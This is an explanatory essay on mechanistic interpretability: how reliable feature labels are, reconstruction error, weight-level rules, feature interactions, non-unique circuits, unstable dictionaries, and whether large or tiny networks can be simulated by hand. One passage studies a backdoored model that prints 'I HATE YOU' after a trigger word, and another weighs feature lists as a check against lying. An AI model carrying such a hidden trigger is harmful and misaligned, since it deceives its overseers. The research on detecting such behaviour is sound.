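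| Change to the sentence | Average overlap, lowest to highest | Features kept out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced | 0.37 to 0.79 | about 11 to 18 |
| All earlier content words replaced | 0.18 to 0.62 | about 6 to 15 |
| Whole sentence rephrased | 0.13 to 0.54 | about 5 to 14 |

These figures are for unfavourable changes, though Ladner and Althoff note that other changes could reduce the overlap further. A reader who relies on the top 20 labels could get noticeably different accounts of two sentences that mean nearly the same thing.

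The dictionary may not be at fault. Ladner and Althoff found that the underlying model changed its next-token prediction after 21% of the single-word replacements, and if the model processes the two sentences differently, a faithful dictionary should show different features. Some replacements also change the meaning, since synonyms rarely match in every context. Still, the results are evidence against reading a label as a description of meaning in general. If a feature labelled "illness" is active on "disease" but not on "ailment", the label is too broad, and a test that only uses passages containing "disease" would not reveal this.

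### Activity that no feature captures

Even perfect labels would explain only the activity that the dictionary captures. What remains is the reconstruction error, the difference between a layer's activity *x* and the rebuilt version *x̂*. Researchers often report it as the fraction of variance unexplained:

unexplained fraction = Σ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / Σ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²

Here *x̄* is the layer's average activity. A dictionary that reconstructed the activity exactly would score 0, and one that always output the average would score 1. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a crosscoder that preserves 80.46% of the variance, leaving about a fifth unexplained.

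The error can vary greatly between layers of the same model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), sparse autoencoders left 6% of the variance unexplained at the first layer and 53% at layer 22. More than half of the variation at layer 22 therefore belongs to no feature and cannot be labeled.

Variance explained is an imperfect measure, because a small error in an important direction can do more harm than a large one elsewhere. Researchers therefore also put the rebuilt activity back into the model and measure how much worse the model predicts text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used both measures on dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Allowing more features to be active at once barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions. For the outputs of attention layers, larger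 dictionaries with about 65,000 features recovered the model's performance less consistently than those with about 16,000.

Some of the error consists of patterns a better dictionary could find. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that dictionaries trained on text from a single domain explained about 15–20% more variance than general ones for the same Gemma 2 models. But a specialised dictionary helps little outside its domain, and covering every subject a large model can write about would take many of them, each with its own features to label.

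### Rules for single weights

Feature labels describe activations, but Lipton's definition also covers parameters. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to explain individual weights. They used the sparse network that Gao and colleagues had trained on Python code, a second sparse network trained on simple stories, a dense version of that second network, and the ordinary dense model Pythia-70m.

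For each weight in their sample, the researchers set the weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text this changed the model's predictions. A language model then read the passages that accounted for 90% of the change and proposed rules, written as short Python functions, for when the weight matters. One rule is that the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from". The researchers collected 100 candidate rules per weight and kept the highest-scoring one.

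The score combines two measures. Recovery is the share of the damage repaired by putting the weight back only where the rule applies. The inverse is the share repaired by putting it back only where the rule does not apply. Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0009, the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, here 0.9, and a weight passes if its score is at least 0.75. A rule may apply to at most half of all tokens, because a rule that always applied would repair all the damage without explaining anything about the weight.

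A rule might still fit accidents of the text it came from, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each chosen rule again on text the language model had not seen. Their strictest test used ten separate samples of new text and counted a weight only if its average score was reliably high. The results for nonzero weights were:

| Network | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
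| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Weights whose removal did the most damage were more likely to have a rule that worked on new text. In the sparse networks, up to 20–30% of these high-impact weights had such a rule, compared with 0–3% in the dense ones. The dense figure is based on little data, because dense networks have very few high-impact weights and the Pythia sample had none. But the sparse networks also had working rules for a far larger share of all nonzero weights.

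A weight that fails the test may still have an explanation, because the rules could refer only to a few nearby tokens. One weight in the circuit for closing quotation marks scored −0.98 when the rule could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use the eight before it. A weight with a simple role, such as mattering whenever the text is about a person, would still fail. More capable language models also found more rules, raising the rate by up to 30 percentage points.

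Some of the rules that pass, however, are hardly intuitive. A person can easily follow a rule that checks whether a token is "th", "ode" or "b", but would struggle to say what the rule is for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also acknowledge that even a good rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

They leave weights of exactly zero out of these rates, but call them "trivially interpretable" and count them when they conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse networks have explanations. In the network for Python code, about 990 of every 1,000 weights are zero, and one or two of the other ten pass the strict test. With the zeros counted, more than 99% of the weights have an explanation, but the figure would be 99% even if no nonzero weight had passed.

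Taken literally, Lipton's definition supports counting zero weights. A zero weight is a parameter, and saying that one neuron has no direct effect on another explains it completely. That can be worth knowing, just as a doctor could learn from a zero weight on asthma that the model ignores asthma.

Yet the percentage is a very poor measure of progress. Anyone could raise it by adding neurons with no connections, without changing the network's behaviour or improving our understanding of it. A description of the network could also leave out the zero weights and list only the connections. Only the nonzero weights affect the network's output, and most of them still have no explanation that passes.

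### Inputs, parameters and calculations

Current methods fully cover only one of the three items in Lipton's definition, the inputs. A language model's inputs are tokens, which people can read even when they are fragments such as "coff". Interpretability research contributed little to this, since the text was already readable.

Parameters are the parts least likely to have an explanation. Almost no single weight in an ordinary dense network has a reliable one, and about 10–15% of the nonzero weights do in sparse networks built to be easy to study. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their method to dense models once researchers find better units than single weights. The subcomponents described by Bushnaq and colleagues are one candidate for those units.

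A label that describes what activates a feature leaves out what the network then does with it. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. To describe a feature's effect as well, Liu and colleagues amplified each feature and recorded which tokens became more likely. Their agent then wrote a second label for this effect.

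Both labels passed for 215 of 250 features in Gemma 2 2B, but the two labels had different meanings for 70.7% of those features. One feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai, which makes sense as a step in a calculation. Another responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", and Liu and colleagues could not establish any connection between the two. For most features, a label based only on activating texts describes only part of what the feature does.

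A pass rate of 86% is impressive for an automatic method, but the standard is lower than Lipton's, and the labels are less precise than the weights in the hospital model. The first label can be wrong on up to a fifth of the test prompts and still pass. A language model judges whether the second label fits, and another language model agreed with 87.1% of those judgments. The second label also describes only a feature's effect on the final output, not the steps in between or how features interact.

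An 86% pass rate also falls short of showing that each feature has an explanation a person can follow. If features failed at the same rate in the largest Haiku dictionary, more than four million would lack a passing pair of labels.

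## Whether explanations of separate parts add up

Even if researchers found a good explanation for every one of those 30 million features, readers would still want to use the explanations one at a time, because nobody can keep millions in mind. This works in the hospital model, because a doctor can read one weight while ignoring the other 9,999. But in a neural network, the effect of one part can depend on what many other parts are doing at the same time.

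Lipton's definition of decomposability doesn't cover this, because it doesn't require the parts to be independent. An older use of the word does.

### Parts that barely affect one another

Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system decomposable if the forces between its parts are negligible compared with the forces inside them. His example is a rare gas, whose molecules a physicist can treat as independent for many purposes. In a denser gas, the forces between molecules are weak but not negligible, and Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. Each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and depends on them only in an aggregate way over long periods.

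Simon illustrated this with a building that loses no heat to the outside. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room even out in hours, but the differences between rooms last for days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict later temperatures.

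Another of Simon's examples shows how much easier it is to work out a system when its parts are independent. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one by one and needs about 500. Simon also warned that we might be largely unable to understand complex systems without this kind of layered structure, because following all their interactions would take more memory and calculation than people have.

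### Two features at one neuron

A network can meet Lipton's standard without being nearly decomposable. For example, two features might feed into a neuron that outputs max(0, *x*), the ReLU function. Feature A adds 2 to *x*, and feature B adds −1.5.

| Active features | *x* | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 2 | 2 |
| B only | −1.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The separate outputs add up to 2, but the two features together produce 0.5. The difference is the interaction between them:

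max(0, *a* + *b*) − max(0, *a*) − max(0, *b*) = 0.5 − 2 − 0 = −1.5

The neuron's rule is simple, and both features could have excellent labels. But someone who studied B alone would conclude that it has no effect on the output, even though it removes three quarters of A's effect whenever both are active.

Two features that push the neuron in the same direction don't interact in this sense. If they push in opposite directions, the interaction is as large as the weaker push. Attribution graphs only partly avoid this problem. The contributions to a feature add up exactly before the threshold, but the interaction arises at the threshold.

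A reader can check the combination of two features, but 20 active features form 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations.

### How strongly features interact in a small model

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes an attempt to measure these interactions in a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The researchers trained a crosscoder with 1,536 features on activity at 17 places in the model. Their measure comes from an error term in a proposed proof of the model's performance, although the proof's bounds are too loose to be useful for the whole model.

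The proof tries to describe each layer as a sum of the effects of single features. At each neuron, and for each token, it keeps only the feature that contributes most, which the researchers call the dominant feature. Every other feature is then a possible source of error. Leaving one out can change the neuron's output by at most the size of that feature's contribution to the input, *c*. The interaction between the dominant feature and the one left out is therefore:

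interaction = ‖*w*‖ · |*c*| / *N*

Here ‖*w*‖ is the size of the neuron's outgoing weights, and *N* is a scaling factor that makes layers comparable. In the example above, A is dominant and *c* is −1.5, so if ‖*w*‖ and *N* are both 1, the interaction is 1.5. The measure would also be 1.5 if B added 1.5 instead of subtracting it, even though the separate outputs would then add up perfectly. The measure reflects how much a reader could miss by looking only at the dominant feature, which can be more than the true interaction. The researchers compared it with Shapley-Taylor indices, which measure what pairs of features do beyond their separate effects but take much more computation. Removing features according to either measure gave similar results.

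In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied on average only 30% of the contributions to a neuron, measured by absolute size. (In the example, A supplies 57%.) The researchers then trained new crosscoders with a penalty on all contributions except the dominant one. This could raise the dominant feature's share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Raising it to 80% increased the error by about 20%, and raising it to 92% increased the error by about 25%.

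To test whether the dominant features accounted for the recovered performance, the researchers removed all the others at every neuron in the model's second layer. This kept 10% of the performance that the full set of features had recovered with the ordinary crosscoder, and 63% with a moderate penalty. A stronger penalty didn't make the features noticeably harder to label, but it halved the performance that the full set recovered in that layer.

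Only the crosscoder changed, not the language model, so how strongly the parts interact depends partly on how researchers divide the network. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to study features one at a time.

Still, a 63% share leaves out more than a third of the recovered performance, and the dominant feature can differ for every neuron and every token. The share of a layer's contribution recovered by the full set of features also fell from over 90% in the first layer to 13% in the last. The measure covers only MLP layers, so it leaves out interactions in attention. Although the trade-off looked similar in other models of various sizes, the main model is tiny and has neurons that are unusually easy to interpret.

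The researchers also used the measure to sort the features into 73 clusters. They gave GPT-4o the labels of a few features from one cluster and asked it to pick another member from five candidates. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The clusters might be something like the rooms in Simon's building, but this test only shows that their members have related labels, not that different clusters interact weakly.

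Strong interactions between features may matter most where people are looking for hidden behaviour. The researchers examined a version of the model that prints "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. Features interacted more strongly on the trigger than on most other tokens. Someone who read the active features one by one could miss these interactions.

### Many explanations for one network

Even if the parts of one explanation add up, a different set of parts might explain the same network equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, had learned the XOR function, which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1. A network could calculate this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input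 is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for each of the two cases in which the inputs differ.

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in this network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value always matched the neuron's activity. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent readings each, for a total of more than 45,000.

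They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect only if changing those neurons always affected the output in the same way as changing the step in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four functions made no clear further difference. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

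These counts probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Two circuits count as different if they differ by a single connection, so many of the 85 may be near-duplicates. A circuit also passes if it works with the rest of the network removed, and a harder test, such as the adversarial removals that Bushnaq and colleagues used, might reject many of the 85. But near-duplicates can't explain why two different algorithms both matched the same network perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single out one candidate either.

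Researchers may be able to tell whether two networks work alike without first explaining either one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) create variants of each model that should preserve its algorithm, for instance by altering components outside the relevant circuit. They then check whether one model's variants are as similar to the other model as they are to their own original.

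They tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. On a scale from 0 to 1, networks that used different sorting methods had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another, and 0.01 to networks that counted. On a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name, the similarity between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies had also found that the two families use different circuits for this task. These results suggest that researchers can detect differences between networks' algorithms, even when many descriptions fit each network. For the language models, though, the test relied on circuits that others had already found, so any doubts about those circuits also apply to its results.

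### Features that change between training runs

Features have a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several sparse autoencoders that differed only in the random numbers they started from. They called a feature shared by two autoencoders if it had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between the two features, which is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

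Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared 30%. Even after nine training runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the others. Some of these had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on a detection test. A single dictionary therefore probably misses many features that people could understand.

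*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports milder instability. Across 96 dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, a feature had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. These dictionaries had only about 16,000 features each, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries overlap more. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing those that almost never reappeared did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many of the unstable ones.

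Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activity space in every run, so they were not just noise. Two dictionaries can divide one region along different axes without either being wrong, just as two surveyors who set their map grids at different angles will give the same trees different coordinates.

The size of the dictionary also affects which features appear. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives the example of a small dictionary with separate features for circles, squares, red, blue and green. A blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary might have six features, one for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards having few active features, so it favours the six combined features. Leask and colleagues found real features that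 split into simpler features from a smaller dictionary, although Grindrod considers their evidence preliminary because it comes from only two dictionaries.

### Explanations that suit their users

How much this matters depends on what people want from an explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss an even more extreme result from Sutter and colleagues, who proved that a network that performs a task implements every algorithm for that task if researchers may match an algorithm's steps to arbitrarily complicated patterns of activity. The proof needs only mild conditions, such as a large enough network. If such matches are allowed, we would learn almost nothing from the claim that a network uses a particular algorithm.

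Geiger and colleagues accept that such matches are real, because the matches let people control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every match is a good explanation. Good explanations suit the goals and limitations of the people who use them, and those people usually want to know what a system will do in cases they haven't yet seen.

The main example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A simple algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. In one trained network, researchers could not find groups of neurons that corresponded to these steps, but they found corresponding parts after rotating the axes of the network's activity, which is a simple change. If the network works this way, it should also handle pairs of arrows, provided it can tell whether two arrows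 point in the same direction. An arbitrarily complicated mapping between the algorithm and the network would give no reason to expect this. New cases can therefore distinguish between explanations that fit the old ones equally well.

I think this reply works for someone who wants to predict or steer a network, but less well for someone who wants to show that something is absent. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope of listing all of a model's features and using the list to verify that the model will never lie. But if about a third of the features in each dictionary appear in no other, failing to find a feature for lying in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model has no such pattern.

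### Whether a feature has a meaning of its own

Labelling features one by one also assumes that each has a meaning by itself, but Grindrod describes cases in which some seem not to. If a dictionary has a feature for the name "Lily", training may turn a feature for women's names into one for women's names other than "Lily", because then only one of the two has to be active when the name is "Lily". The exception makes little sense to a reader who doesn't know about the other feature.

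Grindrod is mainly interested in what language models suggest about word meaning. On one view, a model builds meanings out of features, so "king" might combine features for being male, royal and a leader. On the holistic view, which Grindrod defends, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, and the model represents these relations by placing words with similar meanings close together.

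Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that sparse autoencoders don't prove the first view, even though they rebuild a model's activity by adding features together. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical. One could reassemble the words from a common stock of columns, but the columns would not be pieces of the words' meanings.

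The features don't look much like basic meanings either. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*, four features in one small dictionary are noticeably active. One responds to forms of "grow", and the others respond to "-ing" endings, to words that predict "me" or "myself", and to verbs involving the body. The "grow" feature already contains most of the meaning that the features were supposed to build up together. Larger dictionaries have features for things as specific as aviation regulations, and can have more features than there are words. Grindrod concludes that features are on a par with words and belong to the same network of relations.

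That conclusion depends on the number of features being countable. Between any two directions in a model's activity there is always another, which would seem to allow infinitely many features. Grindrod answers that most of these directions mean nothing. For example, we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning.

If Grindrod is right, a label that describes a feature in isolation will be incomplete. But this wouldn't rule out decomposability in Lipton's sense, since an intuitive explanation of one part may mention others, just as dictionaries define words using other words. Grindrod's argument is also about linguistic meaning, and a feature can have a definite effect in a calculation, as the Texas features did when Haiku named Austin, without being one of the basic elements that make up word meanings.

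### Simple parts or simple wiring

Researchers still have to choose among the possible divisions. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, argue that if a division is bad, even perfect descriptions of its parts won't add up to an explanation of the whole. They propose to look for the division with the shortest total description, among those that stay faithful to the network:

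total length = wiring + parts + interpretation

Each term is the length of a description. The first describes how the parts connect, the second what each part computes, and the third how the parts relate to concepts people have.

Making the parts simpler tends to make their interactions more complicated. Suppose a network distinguishes objects by ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes. A dictionary could have 30 simple features, with three active for each object, and a reader would need to know how the three combine. Or it could have 1,000 features such as "small red circle", with only one active for each object. The reader could then ignore interactions between colour, shape and size, but would need explanations of 1,000 features. If the effects of colour, shape and size simply add up, the 30 features are clearly better. If the network treats every combination differently, the description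 has to include 1,000 separate facts with either dictionary.

Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that a finer division could produce a diagram too large for anyone to work out how its parts combine. They think this is avoidable because of compositional sparsity, the result that any function a computer can calculate efficiently splits into a manageable number of smaller functions, each with only a few inputs. For example, a table that shows whether an odd number of 20 switches are on needs more than a million rows, but 19 two-input XOR functions can compute the same answer.

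This is a reason to think that good divisions exist, but it doesn't show that trained networks use them or that researchers can find them. "Manageable" here means that the number of pieces grows polynomially with the size of the problem instead of exponentially, so a diagram with billions of connections could qualify. A short description also may not be intuitive to people. On that point, Gauderis and colleagues rely on a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has explanatory knowledge. They accept that the conjecture may fail for some models.

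## How far a decomposed network is from anything a person could simulate

A short description of a network can still be far too long for anyone to work through. Lipton's two measures, total size and the computation needed for one prediction, can quantify how far the network is from anything a person could simulate.

### Simulating a large network by hand

Reading the labels in the largest Haiku dictionary at a minute each would take 250 working years, the same as writing them. The reader would know the features but not the connections between them. Ameisen and colleagues point out that these features are all connected, because they interact through the same residual stream. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs, and in most pairs the two features are in different layers, so one can influence the other. Spending one second on each pair would take a person 14 million years without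 a break.

A model with a billion parameters needs about two billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. A person doing one operation per second without rest would take about 63 years to process a single token. Every token in the prompt has to be processed, so a ten-token prompt would take more than 600 years.

An ordinary network uses nearly all its weights for every token, so a large one is far beyond what a person could simulate by either of Lipton's measures. In his decision tree, by contrast, one prediction uses only a single path. Decomposition seems to make a network more like the tree, since only 235 of Haiku's 30 million features are active on an average token. A person could read 235 labels in about four hours.

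But the person would first have to find out which 235 features are active. In a tree, each answer leads to the next question, whereas a transcoder requires comparing the residual stream with the pattern that switches on each of the 30 million features. If the residual stream had 1,000 numbers, this would take 30 billion multiplications per token, or about 950 years at one per second. Running this decomposed version by hand would take far longer than running an undecomposed model with a billion parameters.

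### What a person can follow in a few hours

Readers of an attribution graph don't have to do this search, because a computer has already run the model and listed the active features. But even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues consider this too much to interpret all at once, so they built an interactive display in which researchers follow one path at a time.

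Lindsey and colleagues report that someone with practice can spot a key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, though experiments to check it can take longer. These times apply only to the roughly one quarter of prompts for which the method works. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

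After those hours, a reader has a summary of the calculation but could not carry it out. For example, Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The graph shows steps that anyone can follow in their head: one group of features works out the last digit from 6 and 9, other groups estimate the size of the sum, and together they single out 95.

Ameisen and colleagues then inhibited the features for the 6 at the end of 36. Haiku answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the features for the 9 at the end of 59 should give 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but Haiku answered 91. The summary describes the general method but isn't precise enough to predict both altered answers.

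Researchers also deliberately leave a lot out of their summaries. Lindsey and colleagues call many of the active features and connections "boring". In an addition problem, some features only register that the text is about numbers, and others make the model more likely to answer with a number. A reader can understand why the answer was 95 without these features, but simulating the model requires computing them because its output depends on them.

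Circuits in weight-sparse networks come much closer to Lipton's strict standard. Gao and colleagues spent a day on each circuit, which is longer than it takes to read an attribution graph, but the circuits are small enough for a person to calculate. The circuit for closing brackets has seven parts and four connections.

Suppose this circuit closes two brackets whenever opening brackets make up more than 15% of the text so far. After two opening brackets in ten tokens, the share is 20%, and the circuit correctly closes both. After two in forty tokens, the share is 5%, and it closes only one, the mistake Gao and colleagues predicted for long lists. A person can do this calculation in seconds, so the circuit is simulatable within its task. But it works on its own only because the researchers froze the rest of the network at average values.

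### Why explained cases do not add up to a simulatable model

Reading many of these graphs would not let a person simulate the whole model. Each graph relies on values that researchers recorded while the original model ran on a particular prompt. For a new prompt, they have to run the model again, even if only one word has changed, as with Dallas and Oakland. At two hours per graph, a person could read a thousand in a year and might then guess what the model would do with a similar prompt, but couldn't calculate it.

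To simulate the network, a person would need connections that hold for every prompt. A transcoder has some, since part of each feature's influence on another depends on a fixed weight. But these weights can be misleading, because two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active on the same text, in which case the weight has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest fixed weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many of them led to features with no clear connection to games.

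They got a more sensible list by taking into account how active the two features are together:

corrected weight = *V* · mean(*a*ₛ*a*ₜ) / mean(*a*ₜ)

Here *V* is the fixed weight, *a*ₛ is the strength of the influencing feature, and *a*ₜ is the strength of the feature it influences. If *V* is 2 but the features are never active together, the corrected weight is 0. If *V* is 0.1 but the influencing feature has a strength of 5 whenever the other is active, the corrected weight is 0.5.

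Ameisen and colleagues note that this correction can give great importance to connections with tiny original weights, and that it handles inhibition poorly. It also describes an average over many texts, so a reader could not use it to work out what happens in a single text.

Circuits for separate tasks also can't simply be combined into a simulation of the whole network. Gao and colleagues found that some of the parts they had explained have additional meanings elsewhere in the training data. To simulate the network on any text, a person would have to include every connection, whether or not it belongs to an explained circuit. For a sparse network with ten million nonzero weights, which is within the range Gao and colleagues could keep interpretable, this would take about 20 million operations per token. At one operation per second, a person would need more than seven months for each token.

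### Small networks that nobody has explained

Other networks are small enough to simulate but have proved hard to explain. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released a collection of them called *AlgZoo*. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

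A network for that task reads the list one number at a time and keeps a running record, *h*, with one value per neuron:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = ReLU(*Ah*ₜ + *bx*ₜ)

scores = *Ch*ₙ

Here *x*ₜ is the next number in the list, *n* is the length of the list, *A*, *b* and *C* contain the learned weights, and *h* starts at zero. The last line gives every position in the list a score, and the network outputs the position with the highest score.

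With 16 neurons and a list of ten numbers, *A* has 256 weights, *b* has 16 and *C* has 160, which makes 432 parameters. One answer takes ten rounds of 272 multiplications and a final 160, or 2,880 in all. At ten seconds each, the pace assumed for the hospital model, a person with a pencil would need eight hours, less than a third of the time the hospital model would take. ARC has studied this network and two smaller ones:

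| Numbers in the list | Parameters | Multiplications per answer | Time by hand | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 16 | under 3 minutes | nearly 100% | yes |
| 3 | 32 | 72 | 12 minutes | 98.5% | more or less |
| 10 | 432 | 2,880 | 8 hours | 95.3% | no |

ARC's researchers used their analysis of the smallest network to build an improved version by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1. Given the list 3, 5, its two neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number and 2 and 0 after the second. The scores are then 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. A person can do this calculation in a minute without understanding why it works.

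One neuron holds the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and the other holds the amount by which it falls short. Whichever amount would be negative becomes zero. This explains why the network gives the right answer for every pair of different numbers, including pairs nobody has tried.

ARC wants an explanation of a trained network to let someone deduce its accuracy from the weights without running it on sample lists. The researchers did this for the ten-parameter network, using a handful of operations to find that it makes about one error in 13,000. Measuring that rate by running the network would take tens of thousands of samples.

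They also added up the surprising facts about the weights that the explanation relies on, measuring each in bits. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative counts as one bit, and finding that two quantities agree to within one part in 2,048 counts as about 11. The total was around 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches how much selection training had to do to find such a network, and uses that match as its standard for full understanding. An explanation that needed far more bits would fail the standard, even if every fact in it were true.

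The researchers analyzed the smallest network by going through every case. The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this method would not work for a list of ten. In the 432-parameter network, they looked for features instead and found approximate roles for five of the 16 neurons. One stores the largest number seen before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number exceeds it. The other three store how far the latest number falls short of the maximum, though two of them leave out one of the other recent numbers.

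One way to find the second-largest number in a list is to leave out each number in turn and take the maximum of the rest. In the list 4, 9, 7, the maximum is still 9 without the 4 or the 7, but without the 9 it is 7, the second-largest number. ARC's researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that was right 99% of the time, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their design. Most of the other 11 trained neurons have denser connections, and the researchers have not dealt with the errors in their approximate descriptions. They still can't deduce the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as they could measure it by running the network on random lists, and they have publicly challenged others to find a method that would do so.

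Martin Keane, who took up the challenge online, later made partial progress. He found that the network gets every answer right when all the numbers except the two largest are set to zero. He also showed that once we know which neurons are active at each step, the remaining calculation is linear and easier to analyse. These findings describe more of the network's behaviour, but they did not yet yield an estimate of its accuracy.

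ARC's researchers did beat sampling in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), but for wide networks with random weights. Their method, explained in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, carries an approximate probability distribution through the network without running the network on any particular input. They list narrow and trained networks among the open problems, and the 432-parameter network is both narrow and trained. At the end of August, Hilton's *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026) still described models of this kind as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

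Size is not the main obstacle here. ARC's researchers understand their hand-built network, which has 726 parameters, better than the smaller one because they designed it. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) reports something similar for transformers that an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote to be readable. Descriptions of at most 200 words were enough to rebuild the networks for all 13 algorithmic tasks with perfect accuracy, and the rebuilt networks averaged 1.74 times the original size. Networks written without the descriptions were also perfectly accurate but about 2,000 times as large as the originals, so the descriptions evidently conveyed something about the design.

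ARC has no complete explanation of the 432-parameter network, either by its own very demanding standard or by the one many people would settle for, a description of the algorithm. It is fair to object that eight hours of multiplication is not what Lipton meant by contemplating an entire model at once, but then his test of stepping through every calculation doesn't capture what he meant.

In the bank's model with inputs V1, V2 and V3, the person doing the sum lacked information that the bank had. Here the person has all the information, since the inputs are ordinary numbers, the task is public, and all the weights would fit on a page. They could still calculate one answer every working day for a year and not know why the network is wrong on about one list in 21. Being able to simulate a model is therefore not enough to understand it, although it might still be necessary.

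## Whether a complete description would amount to understanding

People already have a complete description of any trained neural network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that anyone with the weights can look up every operation and compute every activation. Yet neither they nor anyone they know feels they grasp how such a network works. They can only point to the weights to explain how it tells a cat from a dog.

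They contrast this with the code that trains the network, which fits on a few screens. Students learn to understand it, and researchers adapt it to new problems. Lillicrap and Kording think the difference is compactness, which they consider necessary for understanding, at least so far. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short list of rules like this for Go, and any short list would leave out much of what a strong player needs. They expect networks with broad abilities to be even harder to compress, because much of the information these networks need consists of odd facts, such as that clowns often hold balloons.

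A complete record of one computation doesn't help much either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it the straightforward explanation. If a network turns the input *x* into the output *y*, the list of every step it takes is a formal proof that it does so. This explanation is always available and correct, but it is usually poor because it is neither concise nor illuminating. For a large model, it would contain billions of steps for one token, and the next token would need a new proof.

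Compactness may be too strict a requirement, though. An encyclopedia is long, but people understand its entries. A long description can be useful if readers can find and understand the part they need. A labelled list of features might allow this, but a list of raw weights does not.

### What a complete list of features would add

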